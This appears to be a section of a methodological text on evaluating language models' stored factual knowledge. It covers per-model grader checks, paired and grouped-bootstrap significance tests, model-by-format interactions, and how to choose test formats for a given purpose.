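### Grading and testing the difference

The grader's accuracy should be checked separately for each model. Cacioli argues that missed matches do not affect comparisons between temperatures, because the same questions draw the same long-winded answers each time. That argument does not extend to comparisons between models. If two models each answer half of the questions correctly, but the grader misses 10% of one model's right answers and 30% of the other's, they will score 45% and 35%. To check for this, a person should grade a sample of each model's replies without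 knowing which model wrote them.

After correcting the scores for guessing, the evaluator has to check whether a difference could be due to chance. Both models answer questions about the same facts, so the calculation should be paired. Suppose B answers 45% of 300 open questions correctly and A answers 40%. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives B a lead of 5 points with a 95% margin of about 8, so the models might be equal. But if only B is right on 10% of the questions and only A on 5%, the paired margin is about 4 points, which is smaller than the lead. Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation came from variation in question difficulty, which affects both models alike.

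With several claims and wordings for each fact, the usual formulas no longer apply, because answers about the same fact are related. Laubrock handles a similar problem with a grouped bootstrap. To apply it here, the evaluator draws facts at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all the questions and claims about each fact together. The evaluator then recalculates the difference between the models and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval.

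To show that the format affects two models differently, an evaluator has to test for an interaction between model and format. Finding a significant difference between the models in one format but not the other isn't enough, because the two differences may be nearly the same size. In the example of A and B, B leads by 5 points on open questions and by 15 on claims after the correction for guessing. The interaction is the difference between these leads, 10 points, and the same bootstrap gives its confidence interval.

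Hu and Frank tested for an interaction with a regression. A version for comparing models on facts would be

log-odds of a right answer = fact + model + format + (model × format)

The first three terms account for differences in fact difficulty, model ability and format difficulty. The last term is zero if changing the format shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. But the regression doesn't account for guessing, so comparing a weak model with a strong one can show an interaction even when guessing is the only cause.

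An interaction may also depend on the scale. Suppose that adding options raises one model's score from 50% to 70% and another's from 80% to 90%. The first model gains twice as much in percentage points, but the gains in log-odds are almost the same (0.85 and 0.81). The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results. But if one model leads on open questions and the other on claims, no change of scale within each format can remove the reversal.

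### Choosing a format for the purpose

Hu and Frank advise researchers to choose a method based on what they want to measure, since a test meant to reveal an ability differs from one meant to make a model fail. If users will ask a model for facts, evaluators should test it with open questions, under the settings users will have. The wording and length of an answer, and whether the model declines to answer, are then part of the task, so evaluators should not correct for them. They should report wrong answers separately from refusals, because wrong answers can do more harm.

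For a model that will check claims, the best test uses true and false claims, with the false ones containing the kinds of errors people make. The model's criterion for accepting a claim matters too. Suppose an editor has 1,000 claims to check, 900 of them true. Model A would wrongly reject 90 true claims and let 40 false ones through. Model B would wrongly reject 225 and let 10 through. B is better only if letting a false claim through is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a true one. But if the editor can see B's probabilities, a looser criterion would make B better than A however the editor weighs the two errors. With a d' of 2.0 and the usual bell curves, B could accept 90% of the true claims, as A does, and only about 25% of the false ones.

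Estimating what a model has stored requires several formats, because a model may fail in one format even when it has stored the fact. The evaluator can combine open questions, claims to judge as true or false, multiple-choice questions and prompts that include the original passage, each with and without thinking. The report should state whether a fact counts as stored after one success or only after success on every test. If one success is enough, every model needs the same number of attempts, because extra attempts give a model more chances to succeed. Lucky successes will also add up over many tests. Invented facts that no model has seen can serve as a control, because any success on them must come from guessing or from clues in the questions.
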